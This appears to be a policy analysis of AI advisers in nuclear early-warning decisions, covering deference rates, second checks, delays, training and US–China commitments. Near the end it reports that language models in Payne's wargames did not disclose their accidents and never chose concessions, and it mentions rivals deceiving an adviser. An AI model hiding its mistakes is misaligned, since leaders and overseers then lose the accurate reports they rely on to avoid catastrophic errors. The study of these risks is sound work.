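The formula assumes that a deferential leader also believes the adviser when it reports no attack. A frightened leader might instead accept every warning and ignore every reassurance. The table compares four ways of using an adviser when f is 1% and u is 2%. It assumes that the adviser detects 99% of real attacks, the unaided leader detects 90%, and their errors are independent. All values are illustrative.

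| Leader's rule | Mistaken strikes, per quiet night | Real attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the adviser | 2% | 90% |
| Follow the adviser, whatever it reports | 1% | 99% |
| Strike if either the leader or the adviser sees an attack | 3% | 99.9% |
| Strike only if both see an attack | 0.02% | 89% |

An AI adviser prevents the most mistaken strikes when the leader uses it as a veto, striking only if both of them conclude that an attack is coming. If the leader wrongly reaches that conclusion 2% of the time and the adviser 1% of the time, both are wrong together 0.02% of the time, provided their errors are independent. The figure could be as high as 1% if the same misleading reports reach both. Even an adviser with half the leader's error rate makes mistaken strikes more likely if the leader acts on its warnings but ignores its reassurances.

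For nuclear strikes, u is normally far below 2%. The United States and Russia have each had nuclear missiles ready for more than sixty years, or about 22,000 nights, and neither has launched by mistake. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, u on an average night is probably below 1 in 7,000 for each country. An adviser tested one night at a time would need about 22,000 nights without a mistake to show the same.

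The record provides much less evidence about crises. A country that has been through a hundred nights of acute crisis without a mistaken strike could still have a u of 3% on such nights. The record is also biased, because a nuclear war might have left few people to study it. For war in general, Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argued in 1995 that preemptive wars almost never happen.

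### More time to think

Horowitz suggests that software which recognises a launch sooner could restore some of the decision time lost to faster missiles. A leader could then deliberate instead of making a snap judgement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers this especially valuable for the United States, where a president might have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) likewise argues that longer decision times could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation.

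The gain may be small, however. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, notes that American satellites already detect a launch within seconds. Radar can't confirm it until the missile comes over the horizon, and no software can change that. He therefore expects AI to improve the speed and quality of warnings only incrementally. It could still shorten the steps in between, when staff compare sensor readings and brief their superiors. If that work took five minutes and AI cut it to one, the leader would gain four minutes, which might be enough for data from a second sensor to arrive.

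An adviser could save far more time by noticing preparations days before a launch. But early signs are more ambiguous, so an adviser that relied on them would probably raise more false alarms.

AI can also reduce the time leaders have to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI helps make possible the hypersonic glide weapons that shorten warning times. Even when AI saves time, leaders may not use it to think. A military that can assess a warning in one minute may rewrite its plans to respond in five minutes.

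### Evidence that no attack is coming

The hit rate, h, has little effect on the estimated chance of attack after a warning, but a large effect when the adviser gives no warning. Suppose a frightened leader puts the chance of attack at 40% and has a strike threshold of 30%. Without further information, this leader would strike. If an adviser with an h of 0.99 and an f of 0.01 gives no warning, the estimated chance falls below 1%. If h is only 0.3, with the same f, the estimate falls only to 32%, and the leader would still strike.

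A low rate of missed attacks can therefore prevent mistaken strikes. A government that trusts its system to detect a real attack can more safely wait when it receives no warning. It also has less reason to issue warnings on weaker evidence, and its rival has less to gain from a surprise attack. Schelling noted that more money and ingenuity could reduce missed attacks and false alarms at the same time. AI advice makes a crisis safer in this way only if it improves detection without adding many false alarms.

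In the hypothetical crisis, an adviser might report that the rival has moved its missiles but hasn't called up reserves or prepared its bombers. Similarly, Lev Shapkin, the KGB general who had doubts about RYaN, proposed listing only the preparations an attack would require. If one of those preparations is clearly missing, an attack is unlikely that night.

Reconnaissance satellites are a partial precedent. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that they ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence about the other side. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied which countries had such satellites and which became involved in military disputes between 1950 and 2010. Writing for the Lowy Institute, they say that satellites make surprise attacks harder and appear to have contributed to peace.

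Few countries had satellites for most of that period, and those countries may have differed from others in ways that also affected how often they fought. A sceptical analyst can examine a satellite image directly, whereas an AI adviser may provide only an interpretation. Detection also doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to be seen. In an article for Good Authority, Early and Gartzke contrast Russia's use of unmarked troops to surprise Ukraine in 2014 with a larger invasion, which Russia could not have hidden. Russia still launched a larger invasion in 2022.

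### Arguing that an alert is false

Most proposals for AI in early warning would use it to detect attacks. Sankaran wants an algorithm that could produce arguments that no attack is happening when everyone fears one. It would examine an alert from several perspectives, not only the technical one. He suggests training it on past false alerts and warning failures.

Only a few such cases are public, and none involves a real nuclear attack. A program trained only on false alerts could learn to label every alert false, which would make its conclusion worthless as evidence. It could still help by pointing out facts that staff can check, such as a radar that shows nothing or an attack too small to make sense.

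Sankaran presents Stanislav Petrov and the American general Leonard Perroots as people who distrusted the data and feared starting a war. Perroots recommended against raising American readiness when Soviet forces went on alert during NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983. But the presidential advisory board, in a review Sankaran quotes, wrote that Perroots acted "in ignorance" and called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". A well-informed adviser might have recommended a higher alert, which could have frightened Moscow further. It would have had good reason to recommend restraint only if it had recognised that the Soviet forces were probably reacting to the exercise.

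Geist and Lohn (2018) make the broader case for an AI adviser in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drawing on three RAND workshops with AI and nuclear specialists. They argue that an adviser proven effective could reduce human error and make miscalculation less likely through greater transparency. They answer the objection that AI has no data on nuclear war by saying that people have none either. This reply is strong because a president facing a first nuclear crisis has little relevant experience. Language models can also sometimes question a false premise, as Claude did in Payne's First Strike scenario when it noted the gaps in the intelligence.

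Being equally inexperienced doesn't make AI better, though. The workshop participants disagreed about whether AI should advise on nuclear decisions. Some thought people would never let a computer influence such decisions, while others could imagine becoming comfortable with it. The split seemed generational, which suggests that d may rise as younger people take office, even if the advice doesn't improve.

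### Options short of force

A leader who sees only the choice to strike or wait may strike because waiting feels helpless. AI Frontiers notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous options came up in the first days, and officials had time to reject them. An AI adviser could list other options before leaders settle on one.

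An AI adviser can raise the strike threshold by proposing a good alternative to striking. Suppose the loss from striking first (L1) is 60 and the loss from being attacked (L2) is 100, so the threshold is a 0.6 probability of attack. The adviser proposes dispersing the missiles and calling the rival, which adds a loss of 5 whether or not the rival attacks but reduces the loss from an attack to 75. If p is the probability of attack under this plan, striking now gives the smaller expected loss only if 5 + p × 75 is greater than 60, so the threshold rises to about 0.73.

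In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that AI is more useful for exploring how crises might unfold than for predicting what a rival will do. He gave a language model material on doctrine, past crises and wargames, and ran scenarios hundreds of times, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Victories were rare, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining under severe damage. A leader who expected a first strike to succeed quickly might reconsider after seeing such results.

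The same simulations could also make nuclear use seem less frightening. In Keay's runs, first use tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional war, and it usually stayed limited. A leader who believed this might expect to lose less by striking first, and so be more willing to do it. Keay says he reached similar conclusions about when nuclear use occurs from exercises with human players. But he gave the model insights from wargames, so the agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

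It is also uncertain how often an adviser would suggest restraint. In the George Mason wargame, the AI's advice was more defensive than the human team's decisions, but in Payne's games, no model ever chose a concession.

### How trust changes over time

Whether deference helps may depend on whether a government trusts an AI adviser too much, too little or about the right amount when it adopts one. Horowitz describes these as three stages of trust. His example of too little trust is the Union generals in the American Civil War, who kept muzzle-loading guns even though breech-loading rifles had matured.

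The earlier numbers can illustrate these stages, with u at 2% throughout. In the first stage, f might be 4% and d 0.8, so the chance of a mistaken strike on a quiet night is 3.6%. In the second, f has fallen to 1% but d is only 0.2, so the chance is 1.8%. In the third, f is still 1% and d is back at 0.8, so the chance is 1.2%. Mutual deference would be most dangerous if both governments adopted advisers during the first stage.

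Horowitz calls the model notional and notes that some products, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype. He also thinks slight distrust of a reliable missile-warning system might be a useful hedge against automation bias.

Officials may never reach the third stage with warnings of war, because a warning system might run for decades without facing a real attack. Soldiers, by contrast, learned what breech-loading rifles could do by firing them. Developers also replace language models often, so officials could carry their trust in one version over to a new one with different faults and return to the first stage without noticing.

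### Would militaries adopt unreliable advisers?

Horowitz argues that many predictions of nuclear danger from AI assume states will act against their own interests. Militaries want systems that work, and the difficulty of validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. Leaders also want to control escalation, so they have good reason not to hand nuclear decisions to a machine. If he is right, governments would tend to hold back an AI adviser until its false-alarm rate was low.

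Some evidence fits this view. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon gives nuclear uses of AI a low priority. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military. None were for AI to use in nuclear decisions, although published requests might not include secret projects.

But Horowitz's argument about control is mainly against full automation. An AI adviser leaves the leader formally in charge, so a government might adopt one even if it would never automate a launch.

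Competition could also weaken the demand for reliability. AI Frontiers points out that China has deterred the United States with roughly 600 warheads against America's 3,700, yet leaders seem to think that falling behind in AI would mean losing completely. A government that fears this may deploy an AI adviser before testing it properly. Horowitz likewise sees the most danger when there is enough enthusiasm to deploy AI but serious safety problems remain.

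Even a careful government can't fully test how its adviser will perform in a crisis. Its exercises may not reproduce the rival's AI or the deception the rival has planned. According to AI Frontiers, opposing military AIs will probably first interact directly in a live confrontation. Pressure to act faster would then leave less time to notice a fault.

AI Frontiers nevertheless doubts that leaders would follow an AI against their own judgement, because politicians rarely lack self-confidence. If so, d would be close to 0, and the chance of a mistaken strike would stay close to u. The adviser would do little harm but would also correct few of the leader's mistakes. The prediction is less convincing for leaders who have not yet formed a judgement, or who receive the AI's conclusion as an ordinary staff briefing.

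### Is one good adviser enough?

A reliable adviser on one side can reduce the risk, but it can't prevent the other side's mistakes. If neither neighbour has AI and u is 2% for both, the chance that at least one strikes by mistake on a quiet night is about 4%. If one adopts a good adviser (f = 1%, d = 0.8), the risk falls to about 3.2%, and if both do, it falls to 2.4%. But if one has the good adviser and the other relies just as heavily on a poor one (f = 4%), the risk is 4.8%, higher than with no AI.

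A state can benefit when its rival has better warning systems. Russia Matters reports RAND's recommendation that the United States consider compensating for gaps in Russia's early-warning coverage, so that Russian leaders are less likely to launch on a false alarm.

Schelling reasoned that an attack is less attractive when it is less likely to achieve surprise. Suppose peace is worth 1 to a government, a successful surprise attack is worth 1.5, and a failed one is worth nothing. With a 90% chance of surprise, an attack is worth 1.35 on average, which is better than peace. If the rival's warning system improves and the chance falls to 50%, an attack is worth only 0.75. Schelling compared the two states to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it. In a separate article, *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*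 (2005), he says that working with an enemy to prevent surprise attack is compatible with a serious military policy.

Giving AI software to a rival would be harder than giving it a padlock, because the software might improve the rival's targeting as well as its warnings. The rival might also suspect that the software had hidden flaws.

### Knowing that both advisers are reliable

Suppose both leaders know that each has an adviser with an f of 0.1% and follows it 95% of the time. With u at 2%, each would strike by mistake on about 0.2% of quiet nights. If the chance of a planned attack is 0.1%, each leader would estimate the chance of attack, before any warning, at about 0.3%, compared with 2.1% if the rival had no AI. If the leader's own adviser then gives no warning, the estimated chance of attack becomes negligible.

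This knowledge can also prevent a strike after a warning. With an h of 0.99, a warning would imply a 75% chance of attack, compared with about 95% if the rival had no AI. A leader with a threshold of 0.8 would then hold back, but one with a threshold of 0.6 would still strike. Mutual confidence would therefore make a first strike less likely on most nights, though a rare false alarm could still start a war.

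Governments would struggle to gain this confidence. Horowitz points out that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is, and that disclosing details could reveal military capabilities or help a rival improve its own AI. These details could also help a rival find ways to fool the adviser, and Geist and Lohn warn that a rival who can do this might be tempted to strike first.

### Measuring u and f on the same cases

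No published study appears to have measured u and f on the same set of crises. Researchers could give officials and an AI adviser identical evidence about a set of cases, some of which ended in an attack. Some officials would decide alone and others with the AI's advice. The researchers would record the officials' first judgements, whether the advice changed them, and each decision to strike. This would also show whether officials accept reassurance as readily as warnings.

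Most of the cases would come from conventional crises, since these include both real attacks and false alarms. A language model's training data may include how famous crises ended, so the researchers would need to disguise those crises, use secret records, or choose events from after the model's training. The officials would also need to work from cases whose outcomes they don't know.

Comparing small error rates requires large studies. To reliably distinguish a u of 2% from an f of 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 cases without an attack for each. About 200 for each would be enough if the cases were difficult ones that mislead people 20% of the time and the AI 10% of the time. Those rates wouldn't apply to ordinary nights, but they would show whether people or the AI make fewer mistakes when the evidence falsely suggests an attack.

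A military could also run an AI adviser alongside its warning staff without showing either one the other's judgements. The system would log its judgement of each unusual sensor reading before the officers recorded theirs. Comparing these records over several years could show whether the system or the officers raised more false alarms at the first stage of warning. The comparison couldn't show how a head of government would decide in a crisis, or how well the system or the officers would detect a real nuclear attack.

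## Rules and procedures for keeping human judgement effective

Governments that worry about AI and war usually promise that a human will make the decision. This rules out a machine that fires on its own, but it doesn't limit the deference rate, d. If a leader approves every strike the adviser recommends, the chance of a mistaken strike on a quiet night is f, the adviser's false-alarm rate, the same as if the adviser controlled the missiles directly.

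A rule could do more to keep human judgement effective if it specified what the person must do before deciding, such as examining evidence that the AI adviser didn't select. Existing rules rarely do this. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definition of it and no way to hold each other to it.

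### Commitments from 2022 to 2025

The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." about starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and recommendations, but an analyst who forwards an AI warning without questioning it could still satisfy this promise. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge that year. Congress later adopted a narrower policy in its defence act for 2025, which protects human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions but doesn't cover how the president reaches them.

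In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't cover the advice behind that decision or the decision to launch a conventional first strike.

UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, of December 2025, deals with the risks of building AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. Those systems would include much of the software that shapes a warning before it reaches a leader. The resolution isn't binding, and the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it.

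For conventional force, a Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't cover AI advice. An American-led political declaration on military AI from 2023 addresses deference to AI more directly, calling for states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. The declaration isn't binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

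### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

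The first version covers every military decision, while the others cover only major actions. All of them apply to conventional as well as nuclear attacks, so the understanding would be broader than the one reached in Lima. But requiring human involvement is weaker than requiring human control. Both leaders in the hypothetical crisis would meet the involvement requirement by approving whatever their advisers recommended.

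China's account is vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This doesn't contradict the American account, which describes a military commitment, but it doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents human control as something Xi called for, not something the two leaders agreed on.

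No public text settles the difference. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody explained what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Neither has announced any means of verification. For now, the agreement is best described as a spoken understanding that one side has reported.

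Trump and Xi also met President Putin that day. Their joint declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration gave no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

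Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. Such definitions would only settle who decides, so each government would also need internal procedures to change how those people decide.

### Procedures that act on deference

Several procedures might lower d, and researchers have tested some of them. None of the experiments described here involved a decision to go to war, so they can show whether a procedure tends to work but not how much it would change a president's behaviour.

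One option is to have people record their own judgement before they see the adviser's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people choosing which ingredient to replace to cut a meal's carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some saw it only if they asked, and others had to wait for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which suggests that busy officials might look for ways around them.

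Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice can also make people too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. A frightened leader who has already recorded that an attack is coming might therefore dismiss an AI adviser's correct report that none is. It may be safer to have several officers record their judgements separately and show the leader how far they disagree.

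A government could also appoint a team to argue that no attack is coming. Israeli military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, though its purpose was to challenge the belief that all was well. Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model argue against an AI's recommendation during group discussions, and found signs that this helped the groups rely on the AI more appropriately. But people may discount an objection that someone was told to make. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one playing the role. An official who doubts the warning may therefore be more useful than an appointed critic, if they can speak without risking their career.

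Training can include cases in which the system fails. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though many still checked too little. A warning staff could practise with an adviser that sometimes recommends a strike based on faulty data. The leader would have to take part too, since training the staff doesn't lower the d of a president who has only seen the system succeed.

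An adviser can also report how uncertain it is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with an aid that recommended responses to ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a wrong first response. This is encouraging because the pilots were professionals under time pressure. But the display was useful because the aid's confidence was somewhat related to its accuracy. Nobody can check that relation for warnings of war, and if a system were as overconfident as the one in the Air Force test, reporting its confidence would make people defer to it even more.

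A required delay is the simplest procedure. It gives other sensors time to report and people time to find mistakes. If staff exposed half of the remaining false alarms every five minutes, a fifteen-minute delay would leave one in eight, cutting the rate of false recommendations from 1% to about 0.13%. The delay has to be hard to waive, because the leader will most want to waive it when the warning is most frightening. Storing warheads away from their missiles creates a physical delay that doesn't depend on people obeying a rule in a manual.

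### What a second check can do

Suppose an adviser falsely recommends a strike on 1% of quiet nights, and a rule forbids acting on a recommendation until a second check confirms it. The second check has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it is considerably worse than the adviser. If its errors are independent, both are wrong on only 5% of that 1% of nights:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

An independent second check would reduce false recommendations from one night in 100 to one in 2,000. But if the check uses the same data and repeats the adviser's mistakes, the rate hardly changes. This could happen with two AI systems reading the same satellite images, or with a human team that works only from the adviser's summary.

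The table assumes that the adviser has a hit rate (h) of 0.99 and that the second check confirms 95% of the real attacks the adviser detects. All values are illustrative.

| Second check | False recommendations, per quiet night | Chance of attack after both agree, prior 0.001 | Chance of attack after both agree, prior 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.05% | 65% | 99% |
| Repeats half of the adviser's false alarms | 0.53% | 15% | 90% |
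| Repeats all of them | 1% | 9% | 83% |

A second check that adds no information can be worse than no check. If the prior probability of an attack is 0.1%, a leader who thinks the adviser's and the check's errors are independent will raise it to 65% when both warn of an attack. If the check merely repeats the adviser, the correct probability is 9%. A leader with a strike threshold of 60% would wait after one warning but strike after two, wrongly believing that the first had been independently verified.

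Even a good check raises the share of attacks that the state misses from 1% to about 6%, because a real warning must now pass two tests. It also takes time, so a leader who has 14 minutes to decide would have four left after a ten-minute review.

Whether an independent check is worth these drawbacks depends on the strike threshold. The following figures are for the worst night of a crisis, with a prior of 0.05, and ignore the time the check takes. With L1 at 60 and L2 at 100, a leader who always acts on recommendations has an expected loss of about 3.6 without the check and 3.1 with it. If a disarming strike would reduce L1 to 10, the check raises the expected loss from 0.64 to 0.77, because missing an attack then does far more harm than striking needlessly. The states with the lowest thresholds, which are the most dangerous to their rivals, therefore have the least reason of their own to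 adopt a second check.

Their rivals benefit either way. In the earlier example of two neighbours whose leaders defer half the time, the risk of at least one mistaken strike over a thirty-night crisis was 26%. If one neighbour adopts the independent check, the risk falls to about 15%, and if both do, to about 1.5%. This gives each government a reason to care about the other's procedures and perhaps to bargain over them.

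### Measures that need both sides

A direct line between capitals lets a leader ask a rival about a warning, but only if the rival answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among China, Russia and the United States, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

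A rival's answer is also less reliable when it has reason to lie, and a government about to attack will deny it too. Suppose a warning has raised the estimated chance of attack to 37%, and that an innocent rival would send a convincing denial 90% of the time, compared with 60% for one planning to strike. The denial lowers the estimate only to about 28%. It would be much stronger evidence if the rival also did something hard to fake, such as sending missile launchers back to garrison in view of satellites.

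Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a more specialised channel for notifying each other of AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that its purpose was to let each side alert the other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

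It is also unclear whether a false warning from a secret military adviser would count as an incident. An older agreement, made in 1971 between the United States and the Soviet Union, handles this better. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar clause for AI could require notice when an adviser's false alarm has led to a visible change in readiness. If one neighbour disperses its missiles because of a false warning and quickly explains why, the other's staff at least have an innocent explanation to check. The models in Payne's games did not disclose their accidents, and without such a rule a government might also stay silent to avoid revealing a weakness.

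The two governments could go further and assure each other that they will not strike on warnings alone. In the earlier two-sided example, the chance of attack after a warning was 9% if the rival was expected to wait, and 52% if it was expected to strike on its own warnings. If the leaders' thresholds for striking lie between these figures, an assurance they believe could be enough to keep them from striking on a warning. A one-sided promise is weaker because, if the rival's leader strikes on warnings out of habit, the side that made the promise still faces a 52% chance of attack after a warning and a strong temptation to break its word.

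States can make such an assurance more believable by changing their forces. Kimball recommends that they move away from postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation, and that the nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. Even if a firebreak stopped software from changing an alert level by itself, a leader could still order the change on the software's advice.

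Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin also agreed in 1998 to exchange information from their countries' early-warning systems. A later agreement provided for a joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened. The centre would have given each side a second check based partly on the other's sensors, although a government that suspected an attack might not have trusted data from the other side.

### Why software is hard to verify

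An AI adviser is harder to monitor than missiles, which inspectors can count, or silos, which satellites can watch. It is a set of files that engineers can copy, hide or replace in minutes, and the computer that runs it looks the same afterwards. Inspectors might confirm that a program matches an approved version by comparing digital fingerprints, but they couldn't be sure that the military would use that program in a crisis.

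Inspectors would not learn much from access to the program either. Nobody can reliably predict a large language model's behaviour from its internal numbers, so they would have to test it on examples, and it might respond differently to a real crisis. Such testing could also show a rival how to deceive the adviser. The most important variable, d, depends on how a few people will treat a recommendation on a single occasion, so inspectors could not measure it by examining the software.

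In 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin made a promise of this kind when they agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could confirm that the other had changed the targeting data, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement may have improved relations, but a leader facing a warning of attack could hardly have relied on it.

Outsiders can observe procedures more easily than software. Kimball proposes that officials of nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check whether they follow good practice. Auditors could examine whether a second team has its own data, whether staff train with system failures, and how often people have overruled the adviser in exercises. Governments might accept domestic auditors more readily than foreign inspectors, though their rivals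 would have less reason to trust the results. Rivals could also invite each other to watch an exercise in which the adviser recommends a strike and the officers must decide whether to believe it. Observers would see only what the host chose to show, but a government that had never practised refusing such a recommendation would find it hard to stage a convincing exercise.
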